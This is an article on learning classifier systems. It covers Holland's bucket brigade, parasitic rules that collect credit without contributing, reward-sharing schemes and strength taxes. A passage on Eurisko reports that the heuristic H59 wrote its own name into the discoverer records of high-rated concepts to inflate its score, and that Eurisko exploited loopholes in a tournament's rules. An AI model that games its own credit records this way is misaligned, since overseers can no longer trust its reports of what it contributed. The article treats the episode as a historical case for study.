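# Parasitic rules in learning classifier systems and artificial economies of agents

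## How classifier systems pay their rules

A learning classifier system is a computer program that learns by trial and error, using a population of small rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The rules compete to act. Each has a number that records how well it has done, and an evolutionary procedure breeds new rules from those with high numbers. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed the first of these systems in the 1970s. He is best known for inventing the genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe that algorithm as one offshoot of a wider project, a general theory of how populations adapt to changing surroundings.

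Holland ran his later systems as a kind of market. A rule paid for the right to act, and the payment went to the rules whose earlier actions had made its own possible. He intended useful rules to accumulate money and useless ones to run out. Often they did, but some rules collected payments while contributing nothing, and long sequences of cooperating rules tended to break down. How a rule can profit without helping depends on who pays whom. Researchers have returned to both problems for four decades, first in Holland's own kind of system, then in artificial markets of competing programs around 2000, and by 2026 in economies of language models.

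### Credit for early steps

When a player wins a game of checkers after forty moves, the win doesn't show which moves led to it. The deciding move may have been the fifteenth, and it may have seemed unimportant at the time. Working out which moves the player should be readier to make next time is the credit assignment problem. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, calls it the apportionment of credit and traces it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on a program that learned to play checkers. In a system made of rules, the problem is to decide which of the rules that acted early helped bring about a later success.

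One solution is to record which rules have acted, as CS-1 (Cognitive System Level 1) did. Holland and Judith Reitman presented CS-1, the first implemented classifier system, in 1978. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes how the program listed every rule that had acted since the last reward. When the next reward came, it adjusted the reward that each listed rule predicted. It kept or raised predictions that had not exceeded the reward and cut those that had been too high. CS-1 learned a simple maze with seven locations, two actions and two types of reward, and afterwards learned a larger maze faster than an untrained copy. Because its genetic algorithm would otherwise tend to converge on a single rule, CS-1 bred the rules for each of the two actions separately.

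In 1980 Holland revised the design, dropping the record and distributing credit through payments between rules. CS-1 had marked down rules whose predictions were inconsistent, whereas under the payment scheme a rule's standing depends only on what it receives on average. Bull thinks this side effect was, with hindsight, perhaps the most significant difference between the two systems.

### From message to action

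All information in the standard system passes through a shared message list, which serves as its short-term memory. Each message is a string of 0s and 1s of fixed length. Holland called the rules classifiers because each rule's condition picks out a class of messages. A condition is a string of the same length made up of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 111 and 101.

Stewart Wilson worked out a larger example in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (edited by Grefenstette, 1985). His simulated animal senses the eight cells around it, each coded in two digits (11 for food, 01 for an obstacle, 00 for open ground), so each input has sixteen digits. One of his rules fixes eleven of these digits, including the one that signals food in the cell to the east, and recommends a step east. The other five digits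 can each be 0 or 1, so the rule covers 32 different inputs.

The action part of a rule uses the same three symbols, but there a # means "copy the digit in this position from the message that matched". For example, a rule with condition 1##1 and action 0##0 matches the message 1011 and outputs 0010. If another rule has the condition 001#, that output will trigger it on the next round. Rules linked this way form a chain, in which each rule enables the next and the environment rewards only the last.

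A patent by Holland and Burks (1989), *Method of controlling a classifier system*, sets out one round of operation:

1. Sensors turn the state of the environment into messages and put them on the list.
2. The system compares every message with every condition. A rule matches only if each of its conditions (there may be two or more) finds a message that satisfies it.
3. Every matching rule makes a bid, whose size depends on the rule's record.
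4. An auction selects the winners. The list has limited room, so most matching rules may lose.
5. The system erases the old messages, and the winners post theirs. Some of these messages set off actions in the outside world; the rest wait for other rules to match them on the next round.

The method of choosing the auction's winners has varied. In Holland's 1985 paper, the highest bidders win. The patent's preferred method is a lottery weighted by the bids, which gives weaker rules a chance to be tried. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* shows that this choice matters even when no rule pays another, using an example devised by Brian Arthur and Carl Simon. Two rules, "pull arm 1" and "pull arm 2" of a slot machine, are each scored by their arm's average payout, and the system picks between them in proportion to their scores. If the average payouts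 are 3 and 1, the system settles on pulling the better arm only 75 per cent of the time. Although both scores are accurate, this way of using them earns an average of 2.5 per pull, when always pulling the better arm would earn 3.

### The bucket brigade

The number that records a rule's earnings is its strength. Holland named his payment scheme the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass water hand to hand towards a fire. Holland gives the bid of a rule C at time t as

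bid(C, t) = c × r(C) × s(C, t)

Here s is the rule's strength, c is a constant well below 1 (Holland suggests 1/4 or 1/8), and r is the rule's specificity, which grows with the number of fixed (non-#) positions in its condition. Holland describes r as a count, which, taken literally, would let a rule with nine fixed positions and c at 1/8 bid more than its strength. Bull avoids this by defining r as the fraction of positions that are fixed.

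A rule that wins the auction loses its bid:

s(C, t+1) = s(C, t) − bid(C, t)

The rules that posted the messages C matched are its suppliers. If there are n of them, they divide the bid equally, and each supplier S gains

s(S, t+1) = s(S, t) + bid(C, t) / n

On the next round C is the supplier, and collects from whichever rules its message triggers. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active on that round share it equally, in addition to whatever they receive from other rules. These commercial terms describe additions and subtractions on stored numbers. Each operation involves only two neighbouring rounds, so the system, unlike CS-1, doesn't have to remember the sequence.

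A rule therefore keeps its strength only if, on average, it takes in at least as much as it bids. Rules that earn from the environment can sustain large bids, which strengthen their suppliers, and those suppliers then bid more too. Holland calls the environment the system's "ultimate consumer": a rule should be profitable only if the rules that buy from it are, and so on down the chain to a rule that earns a reward from the environment.

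Holland included specificity in the bid formula so that general rules would handle the ordinary cases and specific rules the exceptions. A specific rule outbids a general one of similar strength wherever both match. If the general rule would have been wrong there, losing the auction saves it a payment it would not have recovered, so both rules can survive. Wilson's experiments in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* cast doubt on this. He found that specificity should not affect the amount a rule pays, and that competitive bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged layered sets of general and specific rules. He used a simplified system, and warned that it might not behave like the standard one.

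### Three rules in a chain

In a small example, rules A, B and C form a chain. A sensor message triggers A, A's message triggers B, B's triggers C, and C's action earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids one tenth of its strength (the constant times the specificity is 0.1). No rule supplied the sensor message, so A's payment leaves the system.

In the first episode, A pays 10 and gets 10 from B, B pays 10 and gets 10 from C, and C pays 10 and gets the reward of 100. C finishes with 190, while A and B end with what they started with. In the second episode, C bids 19, which goes to B. B paid only 10, so it rises to 109. A still receives just 10, because B bid before C's larger payment came in. In the third episode, B bids 10.9 and A makes its first profit, of 0.9.

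| Strength after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 episodes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 episode | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 episodes | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 episodes | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| 10 episodes | 163.2 | 337.5 | 686.2 |
| 50 episodes | 899.4 | 969.6 | 995.4 |
| The long run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

C's strength stops growing when its bid equals its income of 100. Its bid is a tenth of its strength, so this happens at a strength of 1,000. B's income is C's bid, which is now 100, so B also levels off at 1,000, and then A does the same. From then on, 100 enters the system at C in every episode, passes to B and then to A, and leaves the system at A.

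In the table, each episode moves B's strength one tenth of the way towards C's, and A's one tenth of the way towards B's. Temporal-difference methods, which became central to reinforcement learning, also adjust an early estimate towards a slightly later one. Forrest and Mitchell credit the bucket brigade, combined with a genetic algorithm, with anticipating temporal-difference learning.

Credit travels back only one step per repetition, so a long chain needs many repetitions before its first rule gains any strength. The final strengths also don't depend on distance from the reward, so a rule at the start of a ten-step detour would end up with the same 1,000 as a rule at the start of the direct route. Wilson ran into this problem with his simulated animal in 1985. Bull quotes Wilson's remark that the system had nothing to favour "the most expeditious classifiers".

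### Strength and breeding

Payments only rank the rules a system already has. To find new ones, Holland's systems run a genetic algorithm from time to time. It picks two parents, favouring strong rules, then cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the pieces. It also changes an occasional symbol at random. The offspring replace weak rules. In an earlier patent by Holland and Burks (1987), *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, new rules modelled on the strongest likewise replace the weakest.

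David Goldberg tested how much the genetic algorithm adds to a classifier system that learned to run a simulated gas pipeline, starting from random rules. He reports in the Grefenstette volume that when the simulation included leaks, the system earned clearly more with the genetic algorithm than without it. Without it, the system caught a larger share of the leaks, but only because it raised the alarm so often, and a great many of its alarms were false.

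Strength decides which rules act now, which ones leave descendants and which ones the system deletes. An error in a rule's strength therefore also affects the next generation. The three-rule chain shows a mild case. If a rule's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its strength, then after ten episodes C has a 58 per cent chance of selection at each draw among the three and A has 14 per cent, even though the chain cannot start without A. The imbalance fades as the strengths even out, provided the genetic algorithm has not deleted A first.

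A fourth rule, D, creates a worse problem. D responds to a sensor message that appears only on the round when the reward arrives, and it posts a message that triggers no other rule and no action. Under the 1985 scheme, every rule active on that round shares the reward equally, so C and D get 50 each. Both settle at a strength of 500, and so do A and B, because C's bids are half what they were. The system still earns 100 per episode, but half of that goes to a rule that does nothing useful, and D is as likely as the others to become a parent. Bull notes that in Holland's 1986 account, unlike the 1985 one, the rules that posted messages do not all share the reward. If the whole reward goes to the rule whose action the system carried out, D earns nothing and loses a tenth of its strength each time it is active.

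D is a parasitic rule, one that earns strength while adding nothing to the system's reward or even reducing it. In 1985, Holland used "parasitize" for a somewhat different case, in which a rule triggers another without doing the work that makes the trigger useful. He expected such a rule to lose its strength eventually, but D keeps its strength as long as the 1985 sharing rule is in place.

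## First reports of parasitic rules, 1983 to 1985

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko that generated a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. This happened two years before Holland described a rule that takes payments without doing the work. Each rule in Eurisko had a rating, and rules could edit the records the ratings were based on. Eurisko had no auctions or payments between rules.

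### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, after the results of his earlier program, AM, had begun to worsen. AM looked for new mathematical concepts by modifying and combining the ones it had, guided by a few hundred heuristics (rules of thumb written as program code). *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. By then AM had moved into arithmetic and number theory, but its heuristics dealt with sets. Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

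Lenat (1983) describes how the program EURISKO kept its knowledge in units, which were records divided into named slots. A unit could represent a mathematical operation or a weapon in a war game. Every heuristic was also a unit, so one heuristic could examine another, copy it with changes or delete it.

The Worth slot held a rating between 0 and 1,000. When Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller, it initially gave energy guns a Worth of 500. The rating fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to withstand the guns. If several heuristics applied to the same task, Eurisko preferred to run the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal. The MyCreator slot named the person who had typed in a unit or the heuristic that had generated it.

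The program's records usually showed when a heuristic was useless. In one case Eurisko tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its preliminary test with an "or". The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, each with only a limited chance of being followed until its record was known.

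H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko generated, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't at first understand what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers. Johnson, a journalist who interviewed Lenat, gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name into their MyCreator slots. He adds that the heuristic had no useful function.

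For this to work, Eurisko must have raised a heuristic's rating when the discoveries recorded under its name did well, and evidently no part of the program checked that the name was correct. Heuristics had to write in such records because their ordinary work included generating new units and filling in the slots. The useless "or" heuristic had failed because its performance was recorded accurately, and H59 avoided this by changing the record.

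Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because any safeguard would have been code, and the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. In doing so he abandoned part of his original plan, in which even the program's control procedure was an editable unit so that Eurisko could improve it. In practice, Eurisko's changes to that procedure always led to bugs.

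Eurisko needed no such protection against another faulty heuristic, which rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marked them for removal. That heuristic happened to be one of the first Eurisko chose to remove. It could have been far more destructive than H59, but it also applied to itself. H59's only effect was to raise its own score, so more running time would only have entrenched it.

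The story of H59 is an anecdote about a single heuristic, but it comes first-hand from the programmer and fits what Eurisko did elsewhere. Eurisko's fleets won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely, Lenat says, by exploiting loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first such hit. Lenat welcomed these loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament. The Worth slot was also a score with a loophole, but he wanted it to measure something other than skill at exploiting the loophole.

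In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared Eurisko with biological ecosystems and markets as ways of evolving competent systems. As a market, Eurisko lacked the charge for acting that Holland relied on to keep rules useful, so H59 could put its name on any number of discoveries without being charged.

### The right message without the work

Holland's rules could not have done what H59 did, because a rule in his system can only post messages, and no message can rewrite a strength. The bucket brigade changes strengths by fixed arithmetic that the rules can't alter, so the system has something like Lenat's protected code from the start. A rule can therefore gain strength only through a payment from another rule or from the environment. Holland's paper in the Grefenstette volume describes how a rule might get a payment it hasn't fully earned.

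The argument concerns rules with two conditions, one that matches messages from the environment and one that matches messages from other rules. A rule can act only if both conditions find a match. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 100 by pulling a lever. The rule that pulls it, the consumer, needs a sensor message that the lever is within reach and a "pull" message from another rule. An honest supplier drives the robot to the lever and posts "pull". In Holland's phrase, it "sets the stage" for the consumer. A parasite posts "pull" without moving the robot.

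Each supplier pays its bid whenever it acts. After the honest supplier acts, the lever is within reach, so on the next round the consumer acts and pays its own bid to whichever rule sent the message. The honest supplier therefore recovers its bid. After the parasite acts, the lever is often out of reach, so the consumer stays inactive and the parasite loses its bid. Holland concludes that these losses will eventually reduce the parasite's strength until it can no longer compete.

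He gives no figures, but his formulas supply them. Let the consumer bid 100 and each supplier bid one tenth of its strength S, and let p be the fraction of a supplier's actions after which the consumer acts. Per action, the supplier receives 100 × p on average and pays 0.1 × S. Its strength stops changing, on average, when the two are equal:

0.1 × S = 100 × p, so S = 1,000 × p

For the honest supplier, p is 1 and strength settles at 1,000. If the robot happens to be at the lever one time in five, p is 0.2 for the parasite, and its strength settles around 200. Each action removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so a parasite that started at 1,000 would fall to about 479 after ten actions and 297 after twenty. If every fifth action brings a payment, its strength eventually cycles around 200, jumping to 244 with each payment and falling to 160 over the next four unpaid actions.

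The parasite therefore loses auctions rather than going bankrupt, because it bids 20 where the honest supplier bids 100. If only one of them can act and the highest bid always wins, the parasite stops acting. It also stops losing strength, since only winning bids are deducted. In a lottery weighted by the bids, it still wins one time in six. Four fifths of those wins earn no reward, so the system's average reward drops from 100 to about 87.

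Competition removes the parasite only where a better rule is available. Holland lets the two suppliers respond to different states of the environment, and where only the parasite matches, it can keep acting at a strength of 200. This is a minor fault. The consumer cannot act without a "pull" message, and the parasite's message does lead to the reward on the one occasion in five when the robot is at the lever, so a strength of 200 is reasonable. Holland similarly defends default rules as often wrong but better than no rule at all.

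The argument depends on the consumer checking the environment. Without its sensor condition, the consumer would pull whenever a "pull" message appeared, even with nothing there to pull, and pay for the message each time. Suppose the honest supplier and the parasite each act alone on half the occasions. The consumer earns 100 after the honest supplier and 20, on average, after the parasite. Its mean income is 60, so its strength settles at about 600 and it bids about 60, whoever sent the message. Both suppliers then also end up at about 600. This consumer is an overgeneral rule, one that applies in too many situations and is right in only some of them. It pays the parasite three times what the more careful consumer did, at the honest supplier's expense.

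### When both suppliers act at once

Holland mentions "a more interesting case" in parentheses at the end of the argument, in which the honest supplier and the parasite are active at the same time, but he leaves it aside as beyond the scope of his illustration. Yet he designed the bucket brigade for what he calls massively parallel systems, in which many rules act on each round. In such systems, it would not be unusual for two rules to post the same message together.

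The same formulas cover it. On each occasion the honest supplier brings the robot to the lever, both rules post "pull", and the consumer acts. Its two suppliers share the payment of 100 equally, and each settles where a tenth of its strength is 50:

0.1 × S = 50, so S = 500

The parasite now collects every time, because the honest supplier does the work the parasite leaves out. The parasite's strength rises from 200 toward 500, while the honest supplier's falls from 1,000 toward 500. After ten joint actions the honest supplier stands at 674 and the parasite at 395, and after twenty at 561 and 464. Strength alone soon gives the system little basis for preferring one to the other.

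| Occasions when both act | Honest supplier | Parasite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 |
| Half | 750 | 350 |
| All | 500 | 500 |

The two rules can be told apart only when they act separately. The middle row covers the case where half of each rule's actions coincide with the other's. Even partial overlap helps the parasite, which gets 50 when it acts with the supplier and an average of 20 when it acts alone. The honest supplier would do better by itself.

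Once the parasite and the honest supplier both have a strength of 500, the genetic algorithm is equally likely to choose either as a parent. If it adds a copy of the parasite, the payment of 100 splits three ways and all three rules settle at 333. A rule with a strength of 400, which the honest supplier used to beat easily, can now outbid it for a place on the message list. If the honest supplier loses its place while the two parasites keep theirs, the robot is again at the lever only one time in five. The parasites then share an average of 20 per occasion and sink to 100 each, but only after the system has lost its reliable route to the reward.

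Whether rules further back in the chain lose income depends on what triggers the parasite. Suppose an earlier rule posts the message that triggers the honest supplier. Without a parasite, the earlier rule receives the supplier's bid of 100. If the same message also triggers the parasite, the supplier and the parasite each pay the earlier rule 50, so its income stays at 100. But if the parasite responds only to the sensors, its 50 leaves the system. The earlier rule then receives only 50 and falls to 500, and so does every rule before it.

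### Sharing the reward or paying it in full

The same problem occurs with the environment's reward at the end of the chain, where the idle rule D took half of C's income. Dividing the reward equally among the active rules keeps the total correct, since a reward of 100 adds exactly 100 to their strengths, but each additional active rule reduces the others' shares. Eric Baum later compared this pattern to the overuse of common land.

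CFS-C, a software package for building classifier systems, avoided that loss by paying the whole reward to every active rule. Rule C then earns 100 however many idle rules are active beside it, and can pass full-sized bids back along the chain. But two active rules receive a total of 200 from a reward of 100. The table compares the two methods, again with each rule bidding a tenth of its strength.

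| Rules active at the reward | Strength of each, equal shares | Strength added per episode, equal shares | Strength of each, full payment | Strength added per episode, full payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 11 | 91 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Under full payment, C's strength can reasonably be read as a forecast of what usually follows when C acts, undistorted by the presence of other rules. D's strength of 1,000 is also an accurate forecast, because a reward of 100 follows whenever D is active. But it doesn't show that the reward would have come without D.

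The two methods also affect breeding differently. Suppose the genetic algorithm has made ten copies of D, and the population also has a second, healthy three-rule chain that earns 100 in other situations. Under equal shares, C and the ten copies get about 9 each. C then bids less, and the strengths of A, B, C and all the copies settle at about 91, while the healthy chain's rules stay at 1,000. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to strength, the copies of D make up about 22 per cent of the parents chosen. Under full payment, all sixteen rules have a strength of 1,000, and the copies make up 62.5 per cent.

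Equal sharing limits parasites somewhat, because each new copy makes the existing ones poorer, but it does this by making the whole chain they are attached to poorer. A, B and C, which do all the useful work in that chain, together get less than 7 per cent of the draws, against almost 19 per cent under full payment. Full payment protects useful rules from dilution, but an eleventh copy of D would be as profitable as the first. Only the room on the message list and the size of the population limit such copies.

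Holland had a reason to pay rules just for being active when the reward came. Credit passes slowly along a chain of rules, and he proposed to speed it up with rules that stay active throughout a long plan, such as going home. Such a rule shares in the reward at the end of the plan. The next time the plan runs, the rule can pass some of that gain to rules active near the beginning. On the round when the reward arrives, the long-active rule may contribute no more than D does, and the payment formula treats them alike.

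Giving the whole reward to the rule whose action earned it stops D. It doesn't stop the parasite at the lever, which gets its income from the consumer's bid, because the bucket brigade still divides that bid among all the rules that sent the right message.

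## Failed chains, idle strength and taxes, 1986 to 1993

Holland reasoned about parasites using a handful of rules. In a full classifier system, many rules bid, breed and disappear, and a useful chain can fail without a parasite. It may break up before credit reaches its early rules, or a newly bred rule may outbid one of its members. Robertson and Riolo (1988) tested two such systems in *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems*. Riolo had written CFS-C, the package that gave the whole reward to every active rule, and Robertson had built a parallel version of it.

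### Letter prediction with CFS-C

Robertson and Riolo tested classifier systems on reading a sequence of letters one at a time and predicting the next. They examined how performance depended on the number of rules and how much the genetic algorithm contributed to it.

In a sequence such as the alphabet, parasites and slow credit should matter little. Each letter has one successor, so the system only has to find 26 rules of the form "if the letter is F, predict G", and none of them needs another rule to act first.

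Other sequences do need chains. In the repeating sequence A, B, C, B, the letter that follows B depends on the letter before it, so a rule that responds to A has to post a message that another rule can use when B arrives. Robertson and Riolo found that the genetic algorithm very rarely created chains, so a special operator had to seed them.

A rough calculation suggests why chains rarely form. If a rule's condition fixes ten positions, a random message matches it once in 1,024 tries. A three-rule chain needs two such matches, which happens about once in a million tries. Breeding from strong rules improves these odds only if incomplete chains gain strength. The bucket brigade can strengthen a chain only once it exists, because a rule whose message triggers nothing gets no income from other rules.

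### Idle strength and three taxes

Under Holland's formulas, a rule's strength changes only when the rule wins an auction or receives a payment. Suppose a rule reaches a strength of 1,000 and then the environment changes so that nothing matches its condition. The rule no longer affects what the system does, but it keeps its strength of 1,000 indefinitely and can still become a parent. If a population contains 20 such rules and 80 working rules with an average strength of 250, the idle rules supply half the parents.

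Credit hoarding is a convenient name for this, although nothing deliberately holds on to the strength. Neither Holland's 1985 paper nor Grefenstette's *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988) uses the word "hoarding". The 1988 paper mentions taxes on strength but leaves their effects to further research.

CFS-C had three taxes. The head tax fell on every rule, so it drained strength even from idle ones. The bid tax fell on every rule that bid, including those that lost the auction, and was meant to penalize rules that bid too often. Without it, a rule that matches nearly every message can enter every auction, lose almost all of them and pay nothing for the losses. The producer tax fell on rules that posted messages, and was meant to penalize those that posted too often and filled the message list.

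A head tax of 0.1 per cent per step halves an idle rule's strength in about 693 steps and reduces a strength of 1,000 to about 7 after 5,000 steps. But the tax also weakens good rules between the times the system uses them. The table shows the strength at which a rule settles if it earns 100 each time it acts and bids a tenth of its strength. Without the tax, every rule in the table would settle at 1,000.

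| Steps between uses | Strength when it bids |
|---|---|
| 1 | 990 |
| 10 | 909 |
| 100 | 487 |
| 1,000 | 55 |

A rule that is always right but rarely applies therefore ends up with low strength, like a rule that applies often and is usually wrong. A lower tax rate would protect the accurate rule, but would also let obsolete rules keep their strength for longer.

The tax reduces strength even more in chains, because every rule loses some of its income to the tax before passing the rest back. In an eight-rule chain that runs once every ten steps, the first rule settles at a little under half its untaxed strength. If the chain runs once every hundred steps, the first rule's strength falls to about 3. A tax that removes idle strength can therefore also weaken the early rules of a chain that works perfectly.

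None of the three taxes depends on what a rule contributes. Under CFS-C's payment method, the idle rule D, which is active whenever the reward arrives, receives the same 100 as C, which earns the reward. If the producer tax takes 2 per cent of strength each time a rule posts a message, both settle at 833 instead of 1,000. The parasite at the lever, which sends the robot's "pull" message without moving the robot, also keeps its five-to-one advantage over the honest supplier. When they act separately, the tax reduces their strengths from 1,000 and 200 to 833 and 167. A proportional tax of this kind can speed up the decline of a rule that earns nothing, but it can't distinguish a parasite from a rule with the same income.

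### Payment for reaching the wrong state

Thomas Westerdale had already shown, in Grefenstette's 1985 volume, that the bucket brigade can favour a useless rule even when only one rule acts at a time. In his example, the rules can act in only three sequences: h-b-c, d-b-e and d-f-g. Rule e brings a payoff of 10, and the other rules bring nothing.

Suppose the three sequences are equally common. Rule b leads to e half the time, so b receives 5 on average and can pass 5 back to the rule before it. Rule h always comes before b, so it receives 5. Rule d comes before b only half the time, and f has nothing to pass back, so d receives 2.5 on average. The bucket brigade therefore ranks h above d as an opening, even though h never leads to a payoff and d leads to one half the time, which makes d worth 5 on average.

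Westerdale calls a payment scheme safe if the changes it makes never, on average, reduce the system's expected payoff. The bucket brigade isn't safe, because in this case it moves choices from d to h. He traces the fault to b, which he compares to a programmer's routine that requests the wrong thing. Rule b can use only the situation that d produces, but its condition also accepts the one that h produces, so b pays h as well.

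Rule h is therefore a parasite, even though it does at least as much work as d. The problem is an overgeneral consumer, like the rule that pulls the lever without checking whether it is within reach.

The alternative that Westerdale proposes credits a rule only when the payoff actually follows. Each rule has a weight that sets its chance of selection. When a payoff arrives, the weight changes by

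payoff × (recent actions − expected recent actions)

Recent steps contribute more to both counts. The expected count is how often the rule would have acted by chance, given its own weight and those of its rivals. If a rule with a one-in-four chance of selection acts just before a payoff of 100, it gains about 75, and the rivals that could have acted instead lose about 75 in total. A rule with no rivals gains nothing.

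Westerdale shows that this scheme is safe in the limit, as the weighting stretches further back in time. It is also noisy, because a good early move gets no credit if a later one spoils the result. He therefore didn't dismiss the bucket brigade, and thought that rewarding rules for reaching useful intermediate states was a sensible way to reduce noise. He later published "Altruism in the Bucket Brigade" in *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (edited by Grefenstette, 1987) and *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* (Westerdale, 1989).

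Grefenstette ran an experiment on the same fault in 1988. His small decision problem resembles the end of a board game, with two starting positions and three moves per game. From one start, a rule called R6 makes the last move, which wins 1,000. From the other, the system chooses between R5, which leads to a narrow win worth 300, and R4, which leads to a position where R6 matches again but loses, for a reward of 0.

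He compared the bucket brigade with profit sharing, a variant of the method in CS-1. Profit sharing waits until the end of the game. Every rule that acted then pays its bid, a fraction b of its strength S, and receives the same fraction of the final reward p:

new S = S − b × S + b × p

If b is 0.1 and the reward is 500, a rule with a strength of 100 rises to 140. It eventually settles at 500, the reward that usually follows its action. Under the bucket brigade, a rule's strength settles instead at the strength of the rule that usually follows it. After 1,000 games, the strengths were as follows.

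| Rule | Bucket brigade | Profit sharing |
|---|---|---|
| R4, leads to the loss | 644 | 4 |
| R5, leads to the narrow win | 300 | 300 |
| R6, wins from one position and loses from the other | 531 | 999 |

Under the bucket brigade, R4 collects R6's bid every time, although every game R4 takes part in ends in a loss. The strength R6 gains by winning other games keeps R4 strong. Under profit sharing, R4 soon stops winning auctions, so R6 no longer acts in the losing position and its strength climbs to almost 1,000.

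The bucket brigade system earned 526 per game and the profit-sharing system 628, out of a possible 650. Tossing a coin between R4 and R5 would earn about 575 on average, so the bucket brigade's strengths seem to have been worse than no information for that choice. Grefenstette built this one small example to show the difference, but it isolates the cause well. The genetic algorithm was switched off, so no new rules interfered, and 1,000 repetitions of a three-step game gave credit plenty of time to travel back.

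Profit sharing needs a record of which rules acted, and Grefenstette warned that it might not work well where many rules act in parallel. A rule like D would then receive the same credit as the others for every successful game in which it was active. He also noted that the method depends on where an episode ends. If a chess program received a small reward in the middle of a game, the moves before that point would get no credit for the final win.

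### Eight steps from the reward

Credit can be slow to reach the early rules in a chain even when every rule is correct. Suppose eight correct rules each start with a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of their current strength, and the last rule receives a reward of 100 in each episode. All eight should eventually reach a strength of 1,000. The last rule gets halfway from 100 to 1,000 in seven episodes, while the first takes 77. After 20 episodes the last rule has a strength of 891 and the first has 100.4, so a genetic algorithm that ran at that point would treat the first rule as almost worthless.

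Holland's remedy was the bridging rule, which stays active throughout a long plan. Riolo's paper in Grefenstette's 1987 volume tested the bucket brigade on long sequences of rules. Grefenstette cites that work as evidence that classifier systems had trouble assigning credit over chains of about eight steps unless they had specially designed bridging rules.

A designer who adds a bridge has to know in advance where the chain starts and finishes. A system that had to discover its own bridges could not use payments to distinguish them from rules that just happen to be active at both ends.

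Grefenstette's larger experiment also used eight steps. The system moved through a grid of 288 states, arranged in 9 rows and 32 columns, going left, straight on or right at each step. The rewards in the last row ranged from 0 to 1,000 and formed two hills with valleys between them. Some starting points left little room for early mistakes. From the top left corner, for instance, the system had to go right on at least seven of the eight steps to reach a maximum reward. Each classifier system started with random rules and could hold at most 128, and this time the genetic algorithm was running.

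He also tested systems descended from LS-1, a program by Stephen Smith that bred whole lists of rules and scored each list by the reward it earned. Kenneth De Jong, in the 1987 volume, calls this the Pitt approach, after the University of Pittsburgh, and Holland's breeding of single rules the Michigan approach. Here are the average rewards over five runs:

| System | What it breeds | How it chooses between matching rules | Average reward |
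|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Nothing | At random | 250 |
| Bucket brigade | Single rules | Bucket brigade strength | 468 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules | Profit-sharing strength | 632 |
| LS-1.0 | Lists of rules | At random | 724 |
| LS-1.5 | Lists of rules | Profit-sharing strength | 791 |
| RUDI | Lists, with related rules placed together | Profit-sharing strength | 943 |

RUDI, Grefenstette's own system, still used the bucket brigade, but to group rules for breeding. Bucket brigade strengths were a poor guide to which rule should act, but they helped identify which rules belonged together, because rules that often act in the same chain end up with similar strengths. RUDI sorted each list of rules by these strengths before breeding, so that rules from the same chain sat next to each other and tended to be inherited together.

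The ranking is harder to interpret than the board-game result. With eight steps and a running genetic algorithm, the bucket brigade's 468 could reflect slow credit, payments to misleading rules, the loss of useful rules, or all three. Grefenstette called the comparison between the two classifier systems inconclusive because it depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune. The success of the list-based systems at least fits the idea that competition between individual rules was part of the problem. A rule in a list reproduces only when the list does, so it gains nothing by taking strength from its neighbours, though a useless rule can still be copied as part of a good list.

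Others kept the bucket brigade but tried to shorten the distance that credit had to travel. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, proposed dividing behaviour into modules, each with its own short chain. Grefenstette illustrates the idea with a visit to a restaurant, where "enter restaurant", "get a table" and "eat" form one chain, and "find door" and "open door" form a lower-level one. With the starting values used above, the first rule needs 87 episodes to get halfway to its final strength in a nine-rule chain, but 27 in a three-rule chain. The benefit depends on having the right modules and on a sensible payment from the upper chain to the lower one.

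In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins and colleagues (1989) combined the bucket brigade with a form of backwards averaging and chunking, which treats several rules as a unit. The hybrid did better on simple mazes, though they describe their experiments as limited.

### New rules in old chains

A chain has to survive while credit makes its way back to the first rule. Longer chains are less likely to survive because they take longer to establish and contain more rules that could be deleted. Suppose that in each episode the genetic algorithm has a 1 per cent chance of deleting any given rule. A three-rule chain has a 44 per cent chance of staying intact for the 27 episodes its first rule needs to get halfway to full strength. An eight-rule chain needs 77 episodes, and its chance of staying intact that long is about 0.2 per cent.

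Deleting weak rules first makes this worse, since the early rules in a young chain are weak no matter how good they are. A fully established chain is safer because all its members have similar strengths.

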